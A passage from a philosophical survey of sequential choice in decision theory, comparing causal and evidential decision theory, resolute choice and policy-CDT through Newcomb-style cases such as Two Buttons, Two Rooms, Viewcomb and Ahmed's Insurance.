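Pressing both is the only ratifiable plan. An agent who is sure she will press only the first would rather press neither, for $15. An agent who is sure she will press only the second, or neither, would rather press both, for $10.

Once she has pressed the first button, though, she can no longer press neither. If she is sure she will press the second button, she expects $10, and leaving it alone would bring nothing. If she is sure she will leave it alone, she expects $12, and pressing it would bring no more. Both acts are therefore ratifiable, and best-equilibrium CDT requires her to leave the second button alone, the act worth $12. This means abandoning the only plan she could have chosen at the start, which permissive CDT allows her to finish.

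This example also relies on a tie, but the tie disappears if pressing both buttons pays $11 instead of $12 when the predictor forecast the first button only. Leaving the second button alone is then strictly better for an agent who is sure of doing so, and a very small chance of error doesn't change that.

Schwarz doubts that the continuation principle is important in its own right. If starting a plan would be irrational, he sees no reason to expect stable attitudes towards the rest of it. An agent who follows best-equilibrium CDT from the beginning never presses the first button, provided that she would judge the forecast by her latest act. She knows that if she pressed the first button, she would leave the second alone. If she were sure of pressing only the first, she would expect $12 but think that pressing neither would pay $15, so pressing the first button isn't stable. Pressing neither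 is stable, because an agent who is sure of it expects $0 and thinks that pressing only the first would also pay $0.

She therefore leaves with nothing, although pressing both buttons would have paid at least $10 whatever the predictor had forecast. No plan dominates hers, because pressing neither button would have paid the most if the predictor had forecast that she would press only the first.

This result is hard to reconcile with Schwarz's explanation of why plans and steps conflict. Leaving aside cases he calls "bizarre", he argues that best-equilibrium CDT stops an agent from carrying out a choosable plan only when being able to control all her acts at once would be a sign that her options are worse. This explanation fits the coin case and the second stage of Two Buttons, where leaving the button alone indicates $12 and pressing it indicates $10. But over the whole of Two Buttons, the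 planner gets $10 and the stepwise chooser gets nothing.

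## Can the theory choose a whole plan and then follow it?

The agent in Two Buttons gets nothing because she would consult best-equilibrium CDT again at the second button. An obvious repair is to have her use CDT only once, to choose a whole plan, and then follow it. If there are finitely many plans, she would never carry out a dominated one.

Choosing a whole plan and then following it requires more than willpower. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two ways an agent might be able to bind herself. She might have extra acts available, each of which takes her straight to the outcome that some plan would have produced, or she might have no extra acts but enough resolve to do whatever she has planned. Only the extra acts help an agent who follows standard CDT at every step. If her plan contains only acts that the theory would recommend anyway, resolve adds nothing. If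 it contains an act that the theory will forbid when the time comes, she can't both carry out the plan and follow the theory. For her to do both, the theory has to change so that it recommends keeping to the plan at later steps.

### Resolute choice and policy-CDT

Edward McClennen defended the best-known change of this kind, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and treats having adopted it as a reason to carry it out, even when she would choose differently if starting afresh. In Utility Cycle, for example, she might plan to order box B and keep it. When the assistant offers to fetch C for $60, swapping has the higher causal expected utility, but she keeps B because that was her plan.

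McClennen defends resolution on the practical ground that it saves money. An agent who can't count on her later self has to pay to restrict what that self can do, and a resolute agent doesn't. David Gauthier argued in 1989 that agents in problems like Newcomb's should evaluate plans instead of single decisions. He didn't base the argument on CDT or EDT, and his theory recommends taking one box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a version that stays closer to CDT, which they call policy-CDT ("policy" is their word for a plan). When the seller offers the two boxes on Tuesday, the buyer follows the policy that CDT would have recommended committing to on Monday. Resolute choice requires an actual earlier decision, but policy-CDT requires only that the buyer can work out what that decision would have been, even if he hadn't thought about the boxes before. Under either approach, he no longer pays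 $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer, because refusing to pay and then buying nothing dominates paying.

### Valuing present and future acts alike

*A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus 2022) starts from Spencer's Two Rooms, where a follower of CDT takes $35 in Room 1 although Room 2 contains an envelope with $40. Rothfus argues that she does so because causalists treat a future act, but not a present one, as evidence of how things already are.

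His version of CDT values the two alike. In the example where ordinary CDT values Room 2 at $26, the agent's credence is 0.4 that A holds the $100 and 0.2 that each box holds $50. If she values taking A later as she would value taking it now, then taking A is worth 0.4 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $50, and taking B is worth the same. She therefore prefers Room 2, as Spencer's Guaranteed Principle requires. But she still takes a box when she gets to the room, and the box she takes is usually empty.

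Rothfus also shows that this version doesn't satisfy the Guaranteed Principle in every problem, so valuing present and future acts alike isn't enough. It can fail when entering a room is evidence about what the room contains. Suppose that Room 1 still pays $35, and that Room 2 contains the $40 envelope and a single box. A 90% reliable predictor put $100 in the box if he forecast that the agent would enter Room 2, and left it empty otherwise. Before she chooses a room, she is 20% confident that he forecast this. Once inside Room 2, she would be 90% confident that the box was full. It would then be worth $90 to her, so she knows she would take it over the envelope. But before she chooses a room, the box is worth only $20 to her, because entering would be evidence that it was full but wouldn't affect its contents. She therefore chooses the $35, although Room 2 guarantees $40.

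She values present and future acts in the same way here. She is certain what she would do in Room 2, and she weights its payoffs by her current credences. The problem arises because her later self would act on different credences. If she could plan to take the envelope and rely on herself to do it, Room 2 would be worth $40 and she would enter. But to follow that plan, she would have to leave behind a box that she would by then value at $90.

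### Are plans options at all?

Spencer holds that only present acts are real options, and cites Joyce and Brian Hedden in support. Hedden takes an agent's options to be the decisions open to her now.

In a well-known example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to write an article. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write it, and the worst would be for him to accept and not write it. He is able to accept and write it, but he believes that if he accepts he will never get round to writing. If the whole plan counts as an option, he ought to accept and write, and so he ought to accept. If only his present choice counts, he ought to decline. The second answer seems better advice, since accepting would leave the editor without an article.

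Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, proposes that an option should contain no information of which the agent is unsure, which leads to the same conclusion. "Accept and write the article" contains a prediction about next month that the professor has good reason to doubt. The constraint still allows some options that take time. Driving to the shops involves many separate movements, but a driver can normally decide on the whole trip at once because she has no doubt that she will complete it.

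So whether a plan is an option seems to depend on whether deciding on it now would be effective. The professor's plan fails this test because he is weak-willed. The plan to enter Room 2 and take the envelope fails it because the agent follows CDT, which will require her to take a box. If she followed a theory that required her to keep to her plans, she could be sure that she would take the envelope, and the plan would pass. To show that resolute choice is mistaken, Spencer would therefore have to show that nobody could rationally have this option, not just that a follower of standard CDT lacks it.

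The toxin puzzle is the usual test of that further claim. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who intends at midnight to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness but no lasting harm, and the money arrives before it is time to drink. By the afternoon there is nothing to gain from drinking, so someone who foresees this apparently can't form the intention. A resolute agent could form it, because she would go on to drink. Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* that even a causal decision theorist can rationally drink the toxin and take one box in Newcomb's problem, but only if her model of the choice represents how her own beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts.

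Resolution has a drawback that is easier to see in Psycho Insurance. An agent plans to press the button and decline the bet. Once she has pressed, she is 90% confident that the predictor foresaw it, so the bet is worth $0.30 to her. She should accept according to both CDT and EDT, and her only reason to decline is that she planned to. The resolute agent prefers her plan to others that she can no longer carry out, such as leaving the button alone. *Deference and Decision*, a forthcoming paper on Rothfus's PhilPeople page, considers a principle that forbids this kind of reasoning: when assessing what to do, an agent should never use the value of events that her evidence has ruled out.

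The same paper pairs this principle with a second one, that if you know what a better-informed version of yourself would do, you should already do the same. No theory that agrees with CDT and EDT whenever those two agree can satisfy both principles. A defender of resolute choice can say that every such theory must violate at least one of the two principles, but the result doesn't cover her own theory, which requires turning down a bet that both CDT and EDT recommend.

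### Can an agent rank plans by expected value?

In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) agrees with McClennen that rational agents choose plans, and that a single act is rational because a rationally chosen plan prescribes it. But he denies that an agent can choose a plan simply by finding the one with the highest expected value.

His example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Say that delivery to the first office is worth 10, delivery to the second is worth 8, and recharging the robot's battery is worth 5. Delivering to the second office and then recharging is worth 13, so it is a better competitor to the plan of only delivering to the first office. Delivering to the first office and then recharging is better still, at 15. Since an agent can nearly always add another worthwhile errand,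 nearly every plan has a better competitor, and a rule that permitted only the best plan would permit none.

Pollock argues that no real agent could construct a plan covering the rest of her existence. If he is right, we cannot solve the problem by comparing only such plans, which nobody can add to. An agent who considered only 300 yes-or-no features of her surroundings would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe (about 10⁷⁸, by the estimate he cites). He proposes instead that an agent should judge a small plan by what it adds to the plans she already has.

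The objection weakens dominance less than it weakens ranking. Suppose plan Q does better than plan P in every state, and the agent could run the same errand after either. Adding the errand to P alone may well make P better than Q, but if the errand is added to both, Q is still better in every state. The ranking is also well defined in problems like Two Rooms, where the description specifies which choice is last. In other problems, someone has to decide where a plan ends, and Pollock's robot shows that the verdict can depend on that decision.

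### Which undominated plan should she follow?

Even where the plans are fixed, ruling out the dominated ones may leave several, and in the main problem cases each remaining plan looks worse than some other plan once the agent has settled on it. A rule of following the top-ranked plan must therefore specify which of the agent's credences determine the ranking. If it uses her credences from before she deliberated, her plan may depend on an arbitrary starting point. If it uses the credences she would have after adopting a plan, then in these cases no plan ranks first by the credences that come with adopting it.

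The choice among survivors can matter more than avoiding dominated plans. The table below gives the average results of the possible courses of action, with a predictor who is 90% reliable in the first two problems and 80% reliable in the third. He is assumed to be just as reliable about people who follow plans:

| Problem | CDT, one act at a time | An undominated plan, followed to the end |
|---|---|---|
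| Psycho Insurance | Press: −$0.50; don't press: $0.30 | Press: −$0.80; don't press: $0 |
| Ahmed's Insurance | Both boxes: −$15; one box: $55 | Both boxes: −$45; one box: $25 |
| Utility Cycle | −$60 | $0 |

In the two insurance problems, an agent who follows a plan always does worse than one who chooses one act at a time, if both start with the same act. The plan requires her to make the less favourable choice about the bet, which costs her $0.30 on average in Psycho Insurance and $30 in Ahmed's Insurance. An agent who plans to press and decline even does worse on average than one who presses, bets and takes the sure loss. Following a plan helps her only if it leads her to a better first act, and CDT's ranking of the plans doesn't ensure that it will.

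The proposal works best in Utility Cycle. CDT doesn't determine which of the three boxes an agent should order, but that doesn't matter here because she breaks even whichever one she keeps. Sticking to her plan saves her the $60 fee.

If there are infinitely many choices, every plan may be dominated. In Satan's Apple, a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that Meacham discusses, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10. Accepting any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could choose a whole plan, she could accept the first ten pieces and stop, for a total of about 0.999. But accepting the first eleven would be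 better still, and so on without end. Meacham handles such cases by letting an agent choose any option whose value comes close enough to the upper limit. A planner who does this blamelessly carries out a dominated plan.

Choosing whole plans changes nothing in a problem with only one choice, because each act there is already a whole plan. If the seller in Adversarial Offer makes no offer on Monday, a buyer who follows policy-CDT buys a box on Tuesday and loses $0.25 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore think that policy-CDT removes the sure loss but does not answer their original objection.

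### A peppermint on Thursday

A plan also needs a starting point, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show how much can depend on it. They use a version of policy-CDT in which the agent follows the policy that CDT would have recommended committing to before the first decision in the problem.

On Thursday, an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. Nothing of importance depends on it. On Friday, a predictor scans her brain and fills the boxes for Newcomb's problem on the basis of the scan. On Saturday, she chooses between one box and both. She can't really commit herself to anything on Thursday, when she gives only a small probability to ever meeting the predictor. But policy-CDT asks what she would have committed herself to if she could. A commitment on Thursday would have shown up in Friday's scan, so it would have influenced what the predictor put in the opaque box. If the predictor is 90% reliable,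 and the agent on Saturday is 90% confident that the million is there, the values are:

| | As a commitment on Thursday | As a choice on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | $101,000 | $901,000 |

On Thursday, committing to take one box is worth $799,000 more than committing to take both. Even if she thought she had only a one-in-a-million chance of facing the problem, the commitment would be worth about $0.80 to her. Under policy-CDT, she should therefore take one box on Saturday.

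Without the peppermint, her first decision is Saturday's, which comes after the scan, so under policy-CDT she should take both boxes. Her choices and payoffs on Saturday are unchanged, yet removing the option to eat a peppermint two days earlier has reversed the recommendation.

The reversal occurs because the forecast counts as a state only if her plan can't affect it. If the problem starts on Saturday, the forecast is already settled, and taking one box is a dominated plan. If it starts on Thursday, her plan can affect the forecast, so the two possible forecasts no longer count as states, and no plan dominates taking one box. A rule against dominated plans doesn't determine which day the problem should start.

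In McClennen's terms, policy-CDT violates separability, the condition that what an agent should do at a choice point depends only on what lies ahead of her. He deliberately gives up separability, so he wouldn't object to policy-CDT on that ground alone. Resolute choice also explains the peppermint case better. If an agent never made a plan about the boxes on Thursday, she has none to follow on Saturday, whatever she ate. If she did resolve on Thursday to take one box, her resolution influenced the scan, and most causal decision theorists agree that she would have had good reason to make it. They disagree with McClennen about whether she should still act on it.

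A defender of policy-CDT could avoid the arbitrariness by always going back to the agent's first decision in life. Nearly everyone made some decision before the predictor came along, so nearly everyone would take one box. Spohn might welcome this, but most causal decision theorists adopted the theory partly because it recommends taking both. The result would also depend on when the predictor made his forecast. *Can you control the past* describes a similar theory, nicknamed "Son-of-CDT", which followers of CDT would adopt if they could rewrite how they decide. They would still take both boxes unless the predictor based his forecast on them after they adopted the new theory.

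Alternatively, planning could start afresh whenever the agent loses influence over something that matters to her later choice. In the peppermint case, that happens with Friday's scan, so she takes both boxes with or without the peppermint. In Adversarial Offer, it happens with Sunday's prediction, so the buyer's plan covers both Monday and Tuesday and he still refuses to pay the $0.20. This rule is less arbitrary, but a tiny change to the case defeats it. Suppose a second predictor adds one cent to each box on Monday night if he expects the buyer to take neither. The buyer loses his influence over that cent overnight, so he has to plan afresh on Tuesday, and under CDT he then buys a box. He foresees this on Monday and pays the $0.20, although refusing and buying nothing would still have been better whatever the predictions were.

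### When a spouse makes the first choice

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's other example, the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the $0.20, and the buyer faces the boxes on Tuesday if she doesn't. They share a bank account, have the same beliefs and use the same decision theory. If that theory is standard CDT, she pays, for the same reason he would have.

Policy-CDT seems to give the same result if it covers only a person's own decisions. The husband and wife each make one choice, so neither has a longer plan to follow. She knows he would buy a box on Tuesday, so she pays. Yet the money and the predictions are the same as in the version where he made both choices and policy-CDT recommended refusing. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear how policy-CDT should deal with the case.

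The theory could treat the couple as a single planner and require the husband to do his part in the plan that would have looked best on Monday. That plan is to refuse the offer and buy a box, so they would lose $0.25 on average instead of $0.20 for certain. It would also be hard to limit this treatment to married couples, since any two people with the same aims and beliefs could claim it. And if a plan isn't an option because the planner doesn't yet control their own later acts, a plan that includes someone else's acts is even less likely to be an option.

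A believer in resolute choice can again appeal to what the people involved actually decided. If the couple agreed on a plan on Monday, the husband can keep to it on Tuesday. If they never discussed the matter, he has no plan to keep to, and his wife is right to expect him to buy a box. But the same is true of a man who makes both choices himself and has made no plan by Tuesday.

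## Is avoiding dominated plans a fair test of a decision theory?

Both resolute choice and policy-CDT would keep an agent from carrying out some dominated plans. That is a reason to adopt either only if carrying out a dominated plan is a mistake, and evidentialists can't hold that it always is. They take one box in Newcomb's problem because one-boxers end up richer on average, even though taking both boxes dominates taking one. So when Ahmed criticizes causalists for carrying out dominated plans, he holds them to a principle that he rejects himself.

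This is a fair way to argue if causalists are committed to the principle for plans as well as for acts. Ahmed thinks they are, and Spencer and Wells report that he finds it "completely unmotivated" to accept the principle for single acts but reject it for sequences. Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, reject it for single acts too.

### A dominated act that looks rational

Their main counterexample is The Semi-Frustrater, in which pressing either button with the right hand earns the agent an extra $5 but makes her easier to predict:

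| Option | Forecast black ($100 in white) | Forecast white ($100 in black) |
|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Pressing a button with the right hand dominates pressing the same button with the left. But the predictor scanned only half of the agent's brain, so he is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and no better than chance about left-handed ones. People who use their left hand therefore average $35 more, and Spencer and Wells think the agent should use hers.

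The averages alone can't persuade a two-boxer, so Spencer and Wells also rely on the fact that left-handers and right-handers choose in equally rich rooms. Comparing what people get with the most they could have got makes the difference from Newcomb's problem clearer. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer always gets the most that her boxes offer, and a one-boxer always gets $1,000 less than the most he could have got. In The Semi-Frustrater, the most on offer is always $105. Right-handers get $90 less than that on average, and left-handers get $55 less.

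A second counterexample involves no predictor. A firefighter on her way to a burning building calculates how well she can expect to do by using each of three doors, writes the results on a card and then loses the card. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which was which, and she has no time to repeat the calculation. Spencer and Wells say she should use the middle door, even if the right-hand door in fact dominates both others, because she can't make use of a fact she is in no position to know. This example matters less for sequential choice, since the agents in the main problem cases can do all the arithmetic. They are more like the agent with the two buttons, who knows which options dominate which.

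### What can guide a choice

Spencer and Wells explain both cases with a condition they call stable access. An agent has stable access to a kind of value if there is an option she can know to have the most of that value, and she could still know this supposing she chooses it. They hold that a kind of value bears on what she should do only if she has stable access to it.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that taking both boxes would pay more than taking one, and she would still know it if she were sure of taking both. In The Semi-Frustrater, whatever she expects to press, another option has a higher causal expected utility. If she is sure she will press the white button with her right hand, she is 90% confident that the money is in the black box, so pressing the black button with her right hand is worth $95 to her and her own choice only $15. If she is sure she will press the white button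 with her left hand, she thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the money, so pressing either button with her right hand is worth $55 to her and her own choice only $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that causal expected utility can't guide her and so doesn't determine what she should do.

They then give an argument for two-boxing that doesn't use the dominance principle. If an agent has stable knowledge that one particular option would in fact pay more than every other, she must choose it. Two-boxing meets this condition. But no plan in Psycho Insurance, Ahmed's Insurance, Two Rooms or Utility Cycle dominates all the others, so the new rule doesn't forbid any of the dominated plans in those cases.

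In Newcomb Insurance, Spencer and Wells agree with Ahmed's judgments if the agent makes a single choice among whole sequences, and with CDT if she makes a sequence of choices. Their condition of stable access explains the difference. With a reliable predictor, none of the four plans is ratifiable, so an agent who chooses among plans has no stable access to their causal expected utilities. An agent who chooses one act at a time does have stable access, because she knows that she will bet "right", and once she is sure of taking one box, or of taking both, the act she is sure of has the higher U. Someone who shares this view won't use the choice among plans to correct the individual choices, because CDT gives the agent no guidance there.

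### The causalist's answer

A causalist can resist the verdict on The Semi-Frustrater. Pressing with the left hand means paying $5 to become unpredictable, and CDT never recommends paying for that, as the traveller's coin in Dicing with Death showed. If the agent deliberates until she thinks the two boxes equally likely to be full, pressing either button with her right hand is worth $5 more to her than pressing either with her left. An agent who uses her left hand also knows, as she presses, that using her right would have earned her another $5, whereas one who uses her right hand knows only that she has probably picked the wrong button.

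A causalist who gives this answer has to say that right-handers choose well even though they average $35 less and the missing money was within their reach. She can't attribute the shortfall to worse opportunities, at least if we measure opportunities by what the boxes hold.

She also still has to give Ahmed a reason for treating acts and sequences differently. Her best reason is Spencer's view that only present acts are options. A left-hander could have used her right hand at the moment she pressed, but an agent who has pressed the button in Psycho Insurance and is now considering the bet can't go back and leave the button alone. If dominance is a rule for choosing among options, it applies to the left-hander but not to the agent in Psycho Insurance. But this defence works only if plans aren't options, which defenders of resolute choice deny.

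### Paying $60 to keep Oliver quiet

Evidentialists also have difficulties with sequences of choices. In Gallow's version of Newcomb's problem, box M always holds $10 more than box L, and the evidentialist takes L on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who can see into both boxes. The game show's producers then offer to let Oliver tell her what he sees.

If she listens, she will take M whatever he reports, because she will then know what each box holds and M will hold more. But for now she values M at $20 and L at $90, so she would rather not know. The producers threaten to take $60 from Oliver if she won't listen. Refusing and taking L is still worth $90 − $60 = $30 to her, which is more than $20, so she lets them take the money.

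The forecast is already settled, so it provides legitimate columns for a table of plans:

| Plan | Forecast L | Forecast M |
|---|---|---|
| Listen, take M | $110 | $10 |
| Listen, take L | $100 | $0 |
| Refuse, take M | $50 | −$50 |
| Refuse, take L | $40 | −$60 |

Refusing and taking L is the worst plan in both columns. A causalist would listen and take M, which leaves Oliver $70 better off whatever the predictor forecast. The evidentialist's reason for refusing resembles the causalist's reason for avoiding Room 2. Each pays to avoid a choice because she expects to choose in a way she now dislikes.

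Gallow bases the story on Wells's problem Viewcomb. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can look into the opaque box for free or pay not to look. An evidentialist will take both boxes if she looks, and beforehand she values this at $101,000. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box, which she values at $900,000. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look.

Wells doesn't think that Viewcomb refutes EDT, because evidentialists still end up richer than causalists. Evidentialists also do better in Gallow's story, where Oliver gets $30 on average from an evidentialist and $20 from a causalist. He would get $90 from someone who listened and took L anyway. Wells calls the corresponding behaviour in Viewcomb insane, because it includes taking only the opaque box after seeing that it is empty. So carrying out the worst plan in the table doesn't make evidentialists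 do worse than causalists here, and their critics need another objection. Gallow objects that the evidentialist cares only about Oliver but still pays, at his expense, to avoid accurate information about what would benefit him.

Causalists can't claim that they would always gather free information. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, notes that orthodox CDT may also forbid an agent to gather it when the act of gathering is evidence about the state of the world. He argues that principled ratificationism, which forbids every option that isn't ratifiable, does better under plausible assumptions. But Spencer and Wells reject that theory because it forbids every option in two decision problems, The Frustrater and The Semi-Frustrater.

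### When does an evidentialist keep to her plan?

Suppose an agent plans to do a and then b. The evidential value of the plan is

V(a, b) = Σ C(k | a, b) · u(a, b, k).

If all she has learned by the second stage is that she did a, her credence in k conditional on b is still C(k | a, b). Each way of continuing therefore has the same value it had at the start, and the plan she ranked first is still the best one open to her. So a follower of EDT in Ahmed's Insurance takes one box and bets "right" whether she chooses the whole plan or one act at a time.

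The argument fails if she also learns something about the predictor's forecast. Before she looks into the opaque box in Viewcomb, her plan for what to do afterwards is evidence about what she will see. Once she has looked, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and the only remaining difference between her options is the extra $1,000. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Rothfus (2020) similarly proves that EDT is dynamically consistent in a restricted class of problems, but says that it has trouble evaluating plans consistently across time in general.

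It is also unclear how EDT applies to a sequence of choices. Everitt, Leike and Hutter, whose agent could sign a contract before facing Newcomb's problem, found two natural ways to extend the theory. At each stage, the agent can treat either her next act alone or her whole plan as evidence.

Suppose that 90% of people who order coffee at breakfast carry a harmless gene, that 10% of people who order tea carry it, and that half of all people order coffee and half order tea. The night before, an agent who plans to order coffee can pay $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if she has the gene. Buying the ticket is no evidence about her genes, so if she considers only that act, she is 50% confident that she has the gene. The ticket is then worth $5 to her, and she declines. If she considers her whole plan, she is 90% confident and the ticket is worth $9, so she buys it.

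In Viewcomb, both kinds of evidentialist will pay to avoid looking, but one will pay more than the other. Suppose the agent thinks beforehand that the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she counts only her next act as evidence, choosing to look gives her no evidence about the forecast, so looking and then taking both boxes is worth $501,000 to her. She will therefore pay up to $399,000 not to look, whereas the other kind of evidentialist will pay up to $799,000.

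CDT has only one natural extension to sequential choice, because it makes no difference whether a causalist supposes one act or the whole plan. When she supposes that she will order coffee tomorrow, she supposes that she brings the order about, and this doesn't change which genes she has tonight. But she can still come to disagree with her earlier plan, because once she has ordered the coffee, she treats the order as evidence about the gene.

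### Sequences that leave evidentialists poorer

Wells designed Newcomb Coin Toss, the case of the box, the light and the pointless $3,000 payment, to be a problem in which EDT costs people money even though everyone has equally good opportunities. Evidentialists lose $1,000 on average and causalists gain $1,000. The evidentialist pays $2,000 not to see the light because seeing it would change what her choice is evidence for.

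If the light is on and the predictor forecast that she would pay for the box, the box must hold the cheque, because he would have left the light off for an invoice. If he forecast that she would take the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only two thirds. Paying is therefore evidence that the box holds the cheque, and the same is true if the light is off. But before she sees the light, her choice is no evidence about what the box holds, so she would rather not pay the $3,000.

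An evidentialist might blame the loss on her inability to bind herself. If she could commit herself to looking and then taking the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold that a theory isn't at fault for bad results that arise only for people who can't bind themselves. Wells replies that causalists can't bind themselves either, and they still do better, so this inability can't explain why evidentialists do worse. He finds more plausible the weaker principle that a bad result counts against no particular theory if the followers of every theory would have to bind themselves to avoid it.

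The weaker principle also helps sort the cases against CDT. When only CDT and EDT are compared, carrying out a dominated plan in Ahmed's Insurance does not by itself count against either theory, because followers of both do so when they bet "right". Utility Cycle does count against CDT, because an evidentialist keeps her box and avoids the dominated plan without binding herself to anything.

Ahmed objects to Wells that evidentialists and causalists are in different situations at the first stage, since each knows which theory she will follow at the second. Besides answering the objection, Weatherson offers a game that it doesn't affect. A fair coin lands, and only the chooser sees it. She says "Up" or "Down". A demon hears her and guesses how the coin landed. Beforehand, he has predicted with near-perfect accuracy what she would say after heads and what she would say after tails. Her payoffs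 are:

| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up", and the demon knows it. Theories differ only about tails. If he predicted "Up" after tails as well, her answer tells him nothing about the coin, and he guesses at random. He also guesses at random if her answer surprises him. If he predicted "Down" after tails, he takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails. Her average payoffs after tails are therefore:

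| Choice after tails | Demon predicted "Up" | Demon predicted "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

An evidentialist compares 34 with 44 and says "Down". The demon foresees this, so he always guesses the coin correctly, and she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT compares the sums of the rows, 74 and 66, and says "Up". The demon then guesses at random, and she averages 127. After tails, followers of both theories have the same beliefs about what they would have done after heads, so Ahmed can't attribute the difference in their averages to different expectations about their own choices.

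Other versions of causal decision theory don't all do as well here. According to Weatherson, Arntzenius's and Gustafsson's theories agree with EDT in this case, Spencer's and Melissa Fusco's permit either answer, and Joyce's makes the answer depend on how likely the chooser thinks each act is when she starts to deliberate.

A test based on dominated plans wouldn't detect the evidentialist's loss. Averaged over the coin, the plan of saying "Up" either way pays 127 if the demon predicted it and 40 if he predicted the plan of saying "Up" after heads and "Down" after tails. The second plan pays 121 and 42 in the same two cases, so neither plan dominates the other. But an evidentialist who chose a whole plan before the coin landed would compare 127 with 42 and plan to say "Up" either way, because that plan is evidence that the demon will be guessing at random if the coin lands heads. Once she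 has seen tails, she no longer cares about the payoffs for heads, and she says "Down".

Weatherson doesn't offer the game as an argument against EDT. He notes that changing the 400 to another amount affects nobody's choice after tails, but if the amount is below 60, evidentialists end up richer than followers of Gallow's theory. So which theory does better depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to both theories at the only point where they disagree. He concludes that evidentialists can't coherently argue from the poverty of two-boxers. That argument depends on which theory an agent would have been best off adopting at the start, and EDT doesn't evaluate acts on that basis. A similar complaint applies to judging a late act by the plan it completes, because the comparison includes alternatives the agent can no longer reach.

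### Can any theory keep to its plans?

Rothfus shows in *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) that, under the assumptions about belief that make CDT dynamically inconsistent, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is also dynamically inconsistent.

Ahmed's Insurance case provides a simpler argument of this kind, from different premises. Suppose a theory never ranks a dominated plan first and, when only a bet remains, recommends whatever CDT and EDT both recommend. With a 90% reliable predictor, CDT and EDT both recommend betting "right" after either first act, but both plans that include that bet are dominated. So if the theory ranks any plan first, that plan includes the bet "wrong". Someone who follows the theory one act at a time won't carry out that plan, because the theory will recommend "right" when only the bet remains. The argument doesn't depend on how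 the theory weighs evidence against causation at the first stage.

EDT avoids the problem by ranking a dominated plan first, and Spencer and Wells can accept such a plan too. Resolute choice avoids it by having the agent make the bet she planned, although CDT and EDT would both now recommend against it. The remaining assumption is about belief. In this example, it is that the agent's first act is evidence about a box the act can't affect.

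In *Academic CV*, Rothfus summarises a dissertation that challenges this assumption. He proposes a principle of Autonomy, which requires a rational agent to treat her acts as evidence only about what they cause. He describes how to turn a causalist's violations of the principle into dynamic inconsistency, and proves that a causalist who obeys it is dynamically consistent. For such an agent, CDT and EDT recommend the same acts. In Ahmed's Insurance, taking one box wouldn't change her confidence that it held the debt, so she would have no reason to abandon the bet she had planned.

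Autonomy is hard to accept when the predictor has a good record. If he has been right about 90% of the people who took both boxes, an agent who takes both and has no reason to think the record doesn't apply to her can obey Autonomy only by ignoring evidence. The principle would also mean that no fully rational agent could face Newcomb's problem as philosophers usually describe it, since her choice would give her no evidence about the forecast.

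Others deny that a rational agent has to be dynamically consistent. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* relies on Hedden's time-slice rationality, which holds that an agent at different times is no more a single decision-maker than two different people are. The agent's earlier and later selves mostly share their values but have different evidence, and neither point of view is privileged. On this account, the sure loss in Ahmed's Insurance is like the loss that Anna and Ben cause their charity, and neither self need have made a mistake. But the evidentialist who pays to keep Oliver quiet need not have made a mistake either, so a causalist who adopts this account can't use that case against EDT.

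Evidentialists might appeal to how Schwarz restricts the requirement. His test covers only cases where no relevant information about the world arrives between an agent's choices, and it asks whether she can then carry out the plan she could rationally choose. Oliver's report, Wells's light and Weatherson's coin all provide such information, so none of these cases shows that EDT fails his test. A causalist can reply that the restriction is too generous in Oliver's and Wells's cases, because the evidentialist knows beforehand that she will do the same thing whatever she learns. She therefore could not blame her change of course on an unexpected discovery.

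### Dominated plans without a predictor

Agents who violate the sure-thing principle can also end up with dominated plans when no predictor is involved. This principle says that an agent who would prefer one option if she learned that some event had happened, and wouldn't prefer the other if she learned that it hadn't, should prefer the first option now. Consider a risk-averse agent who follows Buchak's theory with r(x) = x². She gets $30 if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she can take $30 or enter a draw with a 90% chance of $40 and a 10% chance of nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, the draw is worth 40 × 0.9² = $32.40 to her, so she will enter it. Before the coin lands, the plan to enter on tails is worth only 30 × 0.95² + 10 × 0.45² = $29.10 to her, because it replaces a certain $30 with a risk of getting nothing. She would therefore pay 50 cents now to have the draw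 cancelled, which leaves her with $29.50. If she had refused to pay and then taken the $30 on tails, she would have had 50 cents more in every state. In a 2015 article on abandoning the sure-thing principle, which Spencer and Wells quote, Briggs calls it pragmatically irrational to choose a strategy when a knowably better one is available. Buchak published a reply the same year.

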